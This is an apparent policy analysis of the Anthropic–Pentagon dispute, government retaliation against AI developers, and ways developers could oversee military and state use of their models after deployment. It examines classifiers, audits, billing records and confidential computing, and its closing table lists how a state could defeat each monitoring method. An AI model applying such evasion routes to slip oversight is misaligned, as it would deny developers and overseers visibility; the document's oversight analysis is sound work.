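The injunction then limited the harm. The administration removed the labels and let government employees and contractors continue using Claude, according to PBS's *Appeals court decides against Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle*. The government's lawyers pointed out that Anthropic's revenue had kept growing in the spring. Lin gave this little weight, because growth under an injunction is weak evidence of what would happen without one. The D.C. Circuit, however, described the losses as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm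 to a single private company" in an April order quoted by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, and gave more weight to the department's needs during a war.

Anthropic may have lost its military business for good. *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September the department's chief technology officer said about 90 percent of its classified AI work had moved off Anthropic's models, and that he expected the rest to follow by the end of the month. The department moved most of this work within seven months, even though the secretary had called Anthropic's model exquisite.

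Other officials still wanted Anthropic's newest technology. In April the company announced that it would make its Mythos model available for defensive cybersecurity work, and it gave government partners access. On April 17, Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together on Mythos. According to news reports that Lin cited, the National Security Agency, part of the Department of War, began using the model around then. She thought the government was unlikely to seek such help from a company it really believed to be a saboteur.

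A developer whose model nobody else can match is therefore safer than one with close competitors. This protection lasts only until a rival catches up, and it does little for smaller companies.

### Other ways to put pressure on a developer

In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend two models. Constantin writes that developers in India lost access to them overnight. She doesn't describe the order as punishment for the dispute with the Pentagon, and there is no good public evidence that it was. But the order shows that a government that licenses exports can hurt a developer badly without touching its military contracts. An executive deciding whether to question an army about its use of a model also has to consider how every other agency that regulates the company might respond.

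In the same month, a presidential memorandum required suppliers to get government approval before disabling, degrading or modifying a model that the military depends on. It deals more with interference than with questions. It may even help developers, who can cite the rule as a reason why their questions aren't a threat to shut anything down.

Governments elsewhere could pressure a developer more quietly. The EU's AI Act doesn't apply to systems used only for military, defense or national security purposes, so a European developer that refused a military use would have to rely on its contract. Constantin notes that the developer would have no designation to challenge and no regulator to appeal to. A defense ministry that disliked a supplier's questions could let the contract expire, and the public might never hear about it. The United States has by far the best-documented case of retaliation,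 partly because Trump and Hegseth announced it on social media.

### Evidence of a chilling effect

Trade associations whose members sell to the government told the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in a brief that the consequences included canceled contracts, frozen partnerships, and confusion among companies that had built Claude into their products and didn't know what to remove. The associations' members feared that the government could do the same to them without prior "findings or process".

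A group of 38 people who work in AI also told Lin that the measures discouraged professional debate about the technology's dangers. In the Washington case, employees of OpenAI and Google filed their own brief supporting Anthropic, in their personal capacities. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's copy of the docket also lists briefs for Anthropic from 149 former judges, from former secretaries of the armed services, and from Leon Panetta, a former defense secretary. It lists only one brief for the government, which Thayer filed.

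This is good evidence that companies were afraid and that their costs were real, but weaker evidence that any of them changed what they said to a government customer. The trade associations represent companies that want predictable contracts, so they had an obvious interest in emphasizing the disruption. None of the evidence describes a developer that planned to ask about a use and then decided not to. Such a decision would leave almost no trace, since a company that stays silent out of fear is unlikely to announce it.

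The D.C. Circuit's ruling probably made developers more afraid to refuse. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic argued this in its petition, saying that any US business that turns down the Pentagon's demands risks punishment.

### Why one developer stays silent

Hegseth had reminded Amodei that the department had many other vendors. A developer that hears this has to consider what both its customer and its rivals will do.

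In an example with invented numbers, three developers have equally good models, and each earns $100 million a year from the same army. An honest answer about how the army uses its model would be worth $15 million to each developer, counting its reputation, its legal position and its employees' peace of mind. A developer that asks alone has a 40 percent chance of losing the contract, an expected loss of $40 million, because two silent rivals are ready to take over. If all three ask the same question, the chance falls to 5 percent, because any replacement would ask it too. If two ask and one stays silent, the silent developer can expect to win $30 million of the others' work.

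| What the developers do | Contract | Value of the answer | Expected change in business | Total for one developer (in millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody asks | $100 | $0 | $0 | $100 |
| The developer asks alone | $100 | $15 | −$40 | $75 |
| All three ask | $100 | $15 | −$5 | $110 |
| The two rivals ask and the developer stays silent | $100 | $0 | +$30 | $130 |

A developer that asks alone gains only if the answer is worth more than the expected loss. In this example, the chance of losing the contract would have to be below 15 percent. If asking also carried a 2 percent chance of a designation that cost the company $2 billion, the expected loss would rise by $40 million. A government could therefore discourage questions by punishing one company very harshly, even if it never did so again.

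All three developers would be better off if they all asked than if none did. But each would do even better by staying silent while the others asked, so an informal promise to ask would probably break down. Common terms would solve this only if no developer could drop them to win business, for instance because a law or procurement rule required the same questions in every contract.

The example assumes that the models are interchangeable and that the army dislikes being asked, but neither is always true. The continued interest in Mythos shows how much a better model can matter, and an army that worries about unreliable software may welcome a developer's questions.

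### The antitrust problem

Developers can't simply meet and agree on terms, because US antitrust law prohibits competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. An agreement to withhold a product until the buyer accepts certain conditions can look like an illegal boycott, even when the buyer is the government. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), private lawyers in Washington who represented poor defendants jointly stopped taking new cases until the city raised their fees. The Supreme Court held that the boycott was illegal, although the lawyers argued that they were making a political point.

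AI developers could reply that those lawyers wanted more money, while asking about autonomous weapons earns a developer nothing. An agreement to ask a question also restrains trade less than an agreement to refuse a sale. But good motives aren't a complete defense. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. A cautious lawyer would probably advise against any private agreement on what to demand from a defense ministry, and a government already angry with the developers could sue them.

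Developers can reach common terms in safer ways. Each can publish its own questions, and others can copy them independently. Developers may also lobby together for a law or a procurement rule, because antitrust law generally doesn't apply to joint petitions to the government. A uniform requirement would suit a buyer that wants uniform terms, as the US military reportedly does, but the government would have to agree to impose the questions on itself.

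### Asking without refusing

Anthropic's case doesn't establish how the US government would treat a developer that accepted every lawful use, said nothing to the press and merely asked what had happened. No such company appears in the public record. The sequence of events suggests that the alleged question alone wasn't enough to bring on the punishment. Michael kept exchanging draft contracts with Amodei for two months after the raid in early January, and when Hegseth threatened the company, he demanded that it accept the clause, not that it stop asking questions.

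One of the government's lawyers also distinguished questions from interference, saying the worry was that Anthropic would manipulate its software "instead of merely raising concerns", according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. The D.C. Circuit's reasoning, as Bot Mutiny quotes it, depends on how Anthropic trains its models and on its refusal of the contract term. Asking a question doesn't deny anyone the use of a product, so even the majority's broad definition shouldn't cover a developer that only asks.

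Still, officials used the question against Anthropic once they had other reasons to distrust it. Michael treated it as a sign of what Anthropic might do next, writing that it had raised doubts about whether the company would make its software stop working. Such doubts could be enough in the D.C. Circuit, where two judges suggested at the hearing in May that the government's lack of trust in the supplier, together with the unpredictability of AI, could justify the designation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Lin had rejected lack of trust as sufficient.

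In the United States, a developer that only asks questions runs a smaller risk of retaliation than one that refuses, but the risk grows if it is also in a public dispute with the department. The developer can reduce the risk by agreeing on a procedure for questions in the contract, but this won't protect it from an official who quietly chooses another supplier next time. The developer might never learn that a question was the reason, and it would have great difficulty proving it in court.

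## Forms of oversight that could work after deployment

A developer is less likely to provoke a government if the two agree in advance on how the developer will learn what its model is used for. They can judge each arrangement by what it would detect, who would see the result, what secrecy law would let that person do with it, and whether the state could switch the arrangement off. A state can also escape oversight by moving its sensitive work to another company's model.

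A model tested before release still needs oversight afterward, because governments can combine it with things its developer has never had, such as classified data or military hardware. In *Position*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) warn that it is very hard to estimate how much more capable this makes the model, and suggest monitoring after deployment as one remedy.

### Classifiers with cleared readers

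A classifier on a government network could score every prompt and pass the most worrying ones to cleared employees of the developer. Claude Gov already had a tool that scored prompts, though Anthropic couldn't see the scores. OpenAI says it has both classifiers and cleared researchers for its classified work.

A classifier works best when the violation is visible in the text, as when an officer tells the model to pick targets and send the coordinates straight to a drone. Surveillance is harder to recognize, but the classifier can look for patterns across prompts. An office that matches one phone number to a name may be returning a lost phone, but if it does this 500 times a day, it is probably building a database. Even then, neither the classifier nor the person reviewing its results could tell whether a court had approved the search.

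A cleared employee who confirmed a violation would have to tell someone at the company. The agency could approve a short unclassified form for this in advance, with room only for a category of use and a number. If it instead reviewed each message as it came up, it could classify the embarrassing ones. Even a number can reveal something about operations, so the agency might release the forms only once a quarter.

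An agency that runs the model on its own network could bypass the classifier or stop installing updates. This would be harder on OpenAI's cloud, where every request should pass through classifiers the company controls. The Department of War also plans a working group of AI developers, cloud providers and its own policy and operational staff, according to OpenAI. The group could agree on a common form for alerts. The developers would probably run less antitrust risk than if they met alone, because the government would convene the group.

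### How many alerts a team can read

Suppose a military sends a model 10 million prompts a day, and 1,000 of them break the contract. Suppose also that a classifier catches 80 percent of the violations and wrongly flags 1 percent of the permitted prompts. Each day it would flag 800 violations and about 100,000 permitted prompts, so fewer than one flag in a hundred would be an actual violation.

A reviewer who spends two minutes on each flag and works six hours a day can review 180 flags a day. Reviewing every flag would take 560 people with clearances. A team of ten could review 1,800 a day, less than 2 percent of the total.

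If the team picked its 1,800 flags at random, it would find about 14 violations a day. That is more than enough to discover a large surveillance program, but random sampling works badly for rare events. If the whole military committed only ten violations a day, the team would find about one a week.

The developer could also make the trigger narrower. Goemans and colleagues suggest that cloud providers keep and inspect particular logs only when a very precise classifier finds a specific kind of misuse, such as work on a pathogen. They think the case for inspecting logs is stronger when a suspicious prompt coincides with a surge in computing use, unless a verified customer has a legitimate reason for it. If a stricter trigger wrongly flagged one harmless prompt in 10,000 and caught 40 percent of violations, eight reviewers could read everything it flagged, but it would miss 600 violations a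 day.

| Method | Harmless prompts to read each day | Violations found each day | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read every flag | 100,000 | 800 | 560 |
| Read a random sample of flags | 1,786 | 14 | 10 |
| Read every flag from the stricter trigger | 1,000 | 400 | 8 |

Counting flags by office would require even fewer people to read prompts. If 2,000 offices each sent 5,000 prompts a day, an office that sent no prohibited prompts would average 50 false alarms a day, and chance alone would rarely push that number above 85. An office that sent 500 prohibited prompts would produce about 445 flags, so the developer could spot it without reading any prompts.

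In practice, however, false alarms would cluster in certain offices. A unit that translates militants' messages would trigger them every day, so reviewers would still have to read some prompts from each office at the top of the list. The count would also miss an office that sent only 30 prohibited prompts a day, because it would produce about 74 flags and stay below the threshold. Counting flags by office is therefore good for finding bulk surveillance but poor for finding a few prompts about one person.

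### Usage totals and billing records

A developer could ask an agency for a yearly table of how it uses the model instead of the prompts themselves. Software inside the agency's network could sort the prompts by task, much as Anthropic's Clio does, and release only the totals, showing, for example, that 40 percent of use was translation and 2 percent was matching records to people. The developer and the agency would have to define the categories together, since an agency could otherwise put almost anything under "data analysis".

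Billing records reveal less, but a state can't easily switch them off, because the computing provider has to measure use to send an invoice. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates this kind of monitoring as possible now. Providers already record chip-hours, chip types, power consumption and network traffic. But each provider sees only its own part of a customer's work, and none sees the customer's own servers. The US Department of War has agreements with eight companies for its classified networks, so it could divide a large job into eight smaller ones that wouldn't stand out.

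An overseer can learn little about a customer's purpose from computing patterns. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes classifiers that recognized AI training with 95 percent accuracy from signals such as power and network use. Nobody has systematically tested them against a customer that is trying to hide its work. Distinguishing training from a weather simulation is also much easier than distinguishing the translation of foreign broadcasts from the translation of citizens' phone calls, because both translation tasks would use the chips in much the same way.

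### What confidential computing could add

Confidential computing could let a developer trust a number from a machine it can't inspect. It uses a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a chip that protects code and data even from the machine's owner. The manufacturer fuses a secret key into the chip, and the chip uses that key to sign a statement of what software is running. Anyone who trusts the manufacturer can check the signature.

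An agency could run an approved classifier inside the sealed area and send the developer a signed monthly total of flagged prompts. The developer would know that the approved classifier had produced the total, without seeing any prompts. The agency could see in advance exactly what information would leave its network, which would make the arrangement easier to approve under secrecy rules.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* concludes that this technology still needs research before it can verify AI work against a determined adversary. The paper cites an earlier assessment that detailed verification wasn't possible without directly observing the customer's code or data. The versions it reviewed for AI chips couldn't cover a job spread across several chips, as large models often require, though NVIDIA had suggested that its next generation would.

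Researchers have also repeatedly broken Intel's older sealed environment, SGX. A government that keeps the machines in its own building has the time and equipment to attack them physically. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* therefore recommends the nuclear inspectors' standard of making tampering evident rather than impossible.

Even if the chip worked perfectly, its signature would prove only which program had run on that machine. The agency could still send its prohibited prompts to another model on a different machine.

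### Signed declarations and questions

Once a year, a named official could sign a statement that the agency hadn't used the model for any purpose on a short list of prohibited uses. An agency that knowingly broke the contract could lie, so the main benefit would be to make agency leaders check for violations they didn't know about. The statement would also give an inspector a specific claim to test later. If an agency refused to sign, the developer would notice.

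Australia's experience suggests that a developer should word its requests for assurance precisely. The Australian government requires most federal bodies to publish a statement about their use of AI, though defense and intelligence bodies are exempt. *The Creation and Analysis of Government AI Transparency Statements in Australia* (Pan, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reports a November 2025 search for statements from 173 bodies, which found 101 statements with a median length of 498 words. Every statement mentioned compliance with regulations, but only about 41 percent defined AI. A developer that asks an agency for a general assurance of compliance will probably get one, but it will learn more by asking whether the agency did a particular thing.

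A developer can also make inquiries when outsiders find credible evidence of misuse, as Microsoft did with Israel's defense ministry. This works even if the customer runs the model on its own systems, but the developer depends on someone else to find the evidence first.

### What US procurement rules require

US federal rules already require monitoring of AI systems after purchase, but by the agency rather than the vendor. The White House Office of Management and Budget set out the main rules in memorandum M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025). Contracts must let the agency evaluate a system regularly, for example every quarter, and vendors must provide the access and time for this. The agency should test with data that the vendor can't see.

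The vendor may collect and keep an agency's information only when reasonably necessary for the contract's purposes. A developer that wants to keep prompts to check for misuse should therefore make such checks one of those purposes.

The memorandum also requires agencies, when practicable, to disclose in a request for bids whether they plan a "high-impact" use, in which the model's output is the main basis for a decision with a significant effect on, for example, someone's rights, safety or access to services. A developer therefore learns something about the intended use before it bids. OMB encourages agencies to make vendors monitor performance and correct unacceptable behavior. A vendor can hardly do this without knowing how the agency uses the system, so it could ask for summary reports as part of quality control.

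The rules apply to contracts from solicitations issued since September 30, 2025, according to the OECD. But they exclude intelligence agencies and AI for national security systems, so they don't cover the deployments that developers know least about. Later guidance requires vendors to tell agencies how they build, train and modify their language models, and gave agencies until March 11, 2026 to update their procurement policies, according to Mondaq's *In Bid to Ban Woke AI, White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*. That guidance also excludes the Pentagon's national security systems, and it doesn't require agencies to tell vendors anything in return.

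The military may not have much information to share. Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, traced a hypothetical AI purchase through the Pentagon's guidance for buying software. They found weak or missing instructions on when to retrain a model and what to do if its performance declines, though supplementary documents filled some of the gaps. If an office doesn't track whether its model still works well, it may not track how staff use the model either.

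### Lessons from exported weapons

The United States also checks what foreign buyers do with American weapons. The State Department's Blue Lantern program investigates buyers before and after it licenses an export. In fiscal year 2025, officials began more than 390 checks in 82 countries and closed more than 350, of which 27 percent were unfavorable, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense Export Checks Find Compliance Improvements*. The previous year, more than a third were unfavorable, according to the law firm's *Defense Export Checks Find Continued Problems*. The decline doesn't prove that buyers behaved better, because the cases aren't a random sample. Officials use a watch list to help choose them.

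Refusal to cooperate was the most common reason for an unfavorable finding, with 55 cases, up from 32. The department can respond by denying a license. A developer could similarly decline to supply its next model to a customer that won't answer general questions about use.

A second program, Golden Sentry, covers weapons that the US government itself transfers. According to DSCA's *Golden Sentry End Use Monitoring*, the Pentagon agency in charge obtains promises about authorized use before delivery, and US embassy staff check afterwards. They make at least one routine check each quarter and inspect the most sensitive items every year by serial number.

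These methods suit physical objects. An inspector can count night-vision goggles and check a missile container for broken seals, but can't learn what an army fired its missiles at by counting the ones that remain. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, found in 2022 that the monitoring wasn't designed to detect use for an unauthorized purpose. As of September 2024, officials were still arranging a study of the problem, according to GAO's *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025). A developer checking whether an agency has broken a usage policy is also trying to detect use for an unauthorized purpose.

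Officials didn't always investigate possible violations. In February 2025 the Pentagon was tracking 158 incidents, but the State Department had reported only three violations to Congress since 2019. Of 53 open cases, 23 were more than three years old. One official told GAO that he hadn't investigated a report that an adversary had obtained an American anti-tank missile, although the file included the missile's serial number. The Intercept (2025) described the system as ad hoc. GAO also examined 12 incidents closely and found that the United States had approved at least $46 billion in new arms sales to the countries involved while those incidents were under investigation.

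News and social media revealed 12 of the 158 incidents, and the foreign governments reported 15 themselves, mostly losses, storage problems and modifications. In one case, the sale agreement didn't clearly limit how a country could use an aircraft, so the State Department decided that the country hadn't misused it. An AI contract that defined prohibited uses vaguely would make misuse hard to establish for the same reason.

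A government could run similar checks on AI models that its companies sell abroad. Its diplomats could ask questions that a company can't, and it could threaten to withhold more than software. But officials might be reluctant to use what they learned. A defense official told GAO that staff might not report badly stored night-vision devices for fear of harming relations with the recipient country. Such checks would also be useless when the customer is the exporting government itself. US policy on such checks may change soon, since a February 2026 executive order called for a review of the rules for monitoring sensitive weapons, according to Defense Archives' *United States arms sales experience continued growth in Fiscal Year 2025*.

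### Inspectors general, legislatures and courts

A state's inspectors can see information that its suppliers aren't allowed to see. In December 2025 the Pentagon's inspector general published *Audit of DoD's Enhanced End-Use Monitoring in Israel*. Defense News' *Over $13 billion in US military aid to Israel improperly tracked* (2025) reports that in November 2024 the department had records for only 44 percent of the American items in Israel that required enhanced monitoring, down from 69 percent before the war in Gaza. Investigators blamed staff shortages and wartime conditions. The percentages were embarrassing but didn't reveal where any weapon was. An inspector could publish a similar figure for AI, such as the share of an agency's searches that had a recorded legal authority.

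The figure was also 13 months old when it appeared. Inspectors mainly check whether an agency follows the law and its own rules, so a developer would want the agency to adopt the contract's limits as an internal rule. The executive can also remove its inspectors, as President Trump did in January 2025 when he dismissed more than a dozen, including the Pentagon's.

A legislature can require reports by law and withhold money if they don't arrive. Section 1066 of the US defense authorization act for 2025 requires periodic reports to Congress on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Such reports go to committees that can read classified material, though the developer may never see them. Federal agencies must also publish inventories of their AI uses, but *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (Atkinson and O'Bryan, 2026) points out that the Department of War, the intelligence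 agencies and national security uses are exempt.

Congress had done little to close that gap by July 2026, when Senator Warren was still asking to see the department's AI agreements. A law could require every agency to report each year which red-line categories it had used AI for, under what authority, and how many violations it had found, though the details could stay classified.

Courts act only when someone brings a case. Unlike the targets of surveillance, a developer has a contract to sue under, but secrecy could still defeat the suit. In *General Dynamics v. United States* (2011), a dispute over a canceled stealth aircraft, state secrets prevented the courts from deciding whether the contractors had a valid defense, so the Supreme Court left both sides where they were when the lawsuit began. A developer shouldn't count on a judge to establish what happened on a classified network.

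### Independent auditors with clearances

An outside auditor could examine logs on the agency's own network and tell the developer only whether the agency had kept to their contract. No copy of the logs would leave the building. The auditor would need a clearance and a contract that requires the work. It would be better if the agency were not the only party choosing or paying the auditor.

AI companies have begun to admit outsiders on comparable terms. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had access similar to that of Anthropic's employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. The next month, OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors.

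These assessors examine the companies and their models, while the auditor would examine a government. That government could end the audit by revoking the auditor's clearance, and a US court might refuse to review the decision. The developer would at least notice that it was no longer receiving the yearly answer.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a proposed four-level scale for AI audits. The highest level includes short-notice inspections and continuous monitoring for deception, and the people who proposed it say it isn't yet feasible. A yearly check of sampled logs against a written list is much less ambitious. It could find a program that had run for months, unless the agency ran it on a system without logs.

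### Evidence that anyone can collect

Atkinson and O'Bryan studied government use of AI from public evidence by measuring how much text in government documents appeared to come from a language model. They introduce the approach with an example from 1954, when the economist Armen Alchian worked out from share prices that lithium was the fuel in the new hydrogen bomb.

Researchers collected 3,068 documents from four American and six Chinese sources, including military publications, science agencies and regulators. They compared documents from 2024 to April 2026 with a baseline from 2021, before ChatGPT. Pangram, a commercial detector, divided each document into passages and estimated what fraction was AI-generated.

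The baseline was close to zero in every source. By 2026 the average had risen to 7 percent of the text in the Chinese sources (95 percent confidence interval 2 to 12) and 5 percent in the American ones (1 to 11). Four of the ten sources showed a statistically significant signal. China's internet regulator scored 13 percent and its science ministry 11 percent, two of the highest Chinese scores. The highest American scores were 10 percent for *Military Review*, an army journal, and 8 percent for news from the military research agency DARPA. The White House science office and AI-related documents in the *Federal Register*, where the government publishes its rules, showed no signal.

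Some samples were very small, with only 13 DARPA articles and five from the White House science office in the 2026 figures. Detectors make mistakes, writers can disguise AI text, and there is little independent evidence of how well Pangram works in Chinese. Pangram also helped fund the study.

Checking a government's published documents for AI-written text is a good way for outsiders to learn which parts of that government have adopted AI. It requires no clearance, and a state can avoid detection only by editing its documents or publishing less. But the method can't yet identify which company's model wrote a passage, and it can't examine transcripts from surveillance programs because they aren't published. A developer will therefore learn more about misuse from procurement notices, court files and journalists' sources.

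### One ministry, four deployments

Suppose an interior ministry buys a model to transcribe 25 hours of public hearings a day. The contract prohibits using it on intercepted communications, but one department starts transcribing 200,000 intercepted phone calls a day, averaging three minutes each, and searching them for names. The ministry's use rises to about 10,000 hours of audio a day.

**On the developer's cloud**, the bill shows a 400-fold increase almost immediately. A classifier might not flag the transcripts, because most of the calls are about dinner or money. It is more likely to flag a search such as "list everyone who mentioned the demonstration". If it does, an approved reviewer can open the stored text and confirm what the department is doing. The developer then has good evidence and can question the ministry and suspend the account, but its reviewer has also read private calls.

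In an enterprise account where the customer holds the monitoring data, an alert goes to the ministry's own staff, some of whom may have ordered the work. The developer might learn the category of the alert, but it can't read the calls being transcribed. It can still see from the bill how much the ministry uses the model, unless it sells through a cloud provider that keeps the detailed usage records. The developer could ask what the ministry is transcribing and, if the answer is old court recordings, when the job will finish. Because an archive is finite, heavy usage long after that date could suggest that the ministry is transcribing new calls.

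On a classified network, the ministry or its contractor holds the billing records, the logs and any classifier scores. Without a reporting clause, the developer might see only a request for more capacity or a support ticket about errors in recognizing a regional dialect. A cleared engineer who fixed the problem might understand exactly how the ministry was using the model but be unable to tell headquarters. If the contract provided for an auditor or an approved reporting form, the developer could receive a one-line notice that a prohibited use had occurred. It could then withhold the next version, but it probably couldn't stop the ministry from using the current one.

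**When the model runs on the ministry's own servers**, the developer may receive only a flat license fee, which doesn't show how much the model is used. If the ministry downloaded published weights, the developer doesn't have even that. It might first learn about the ministry's use from a large purchase of chips, an official who talks to a journalist, or a prosecutor who quotes a suspiciously good transcript in court. The developer can ask the ministry about it, but the ministry can ignore the question and keep using the model.

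The table compares the options across these deployments. "By contract" means that the option works only if the parties agreed on it beforehand.

| Option | Developer's cloud | Enterprise account, customer holds the data | Classified network | Customer's own servers | How the state could defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier with human readers | Works now | Customer reads the alerts | By contract, with cleared readers | By contract; easy to remove | Bypass it or use another model |
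| Usage totals by task | Works now | By contract | By contract, if cleared for release | By contract; hard to check | Mislabel the tasks |
| Billing records | Work now | Work now, for whoever sends the bill | Usually with the contractor or agency | None | Divide the work among suppliers |
| Confidential computing | Rarely needed | Needs more research | Needs more research | Needs more research | Run the work on other machines |
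| Signed declaration | By contract | By contract | By contract | By contract | Lie or refuse to sign |
| Question after outside evidence | Works; logs can test the answer | Works; bills can test the answer | Works, but secrecy may prevent an answer | Works, but the answer is hard to test | Refuse to answer |
| Monitoring terms under M-25-22 | US civilian agencies | US civilian agencies | Excludes national security systems | US civilian agencies, if they bought the model | Classify the system as national security |
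| Checks by the exporting state | Foreign customers only | Foreign customers only | Foreign customers only, with limited access | Foreign customers only | Refuse access |
| Inspector general or legislature | Where the law provides | Where the law provides | Best placed to see secret records | Where the law provides | Dismiss the inspector or withhold records |
| Cleared independent auditor | Rarely needed | By contract | By contract | By contract | Revoke the clearance |
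| Public evidence | Weak | Weak | Weak, mostly from leaks | Often the only evidence | Publish less and punish leaks |
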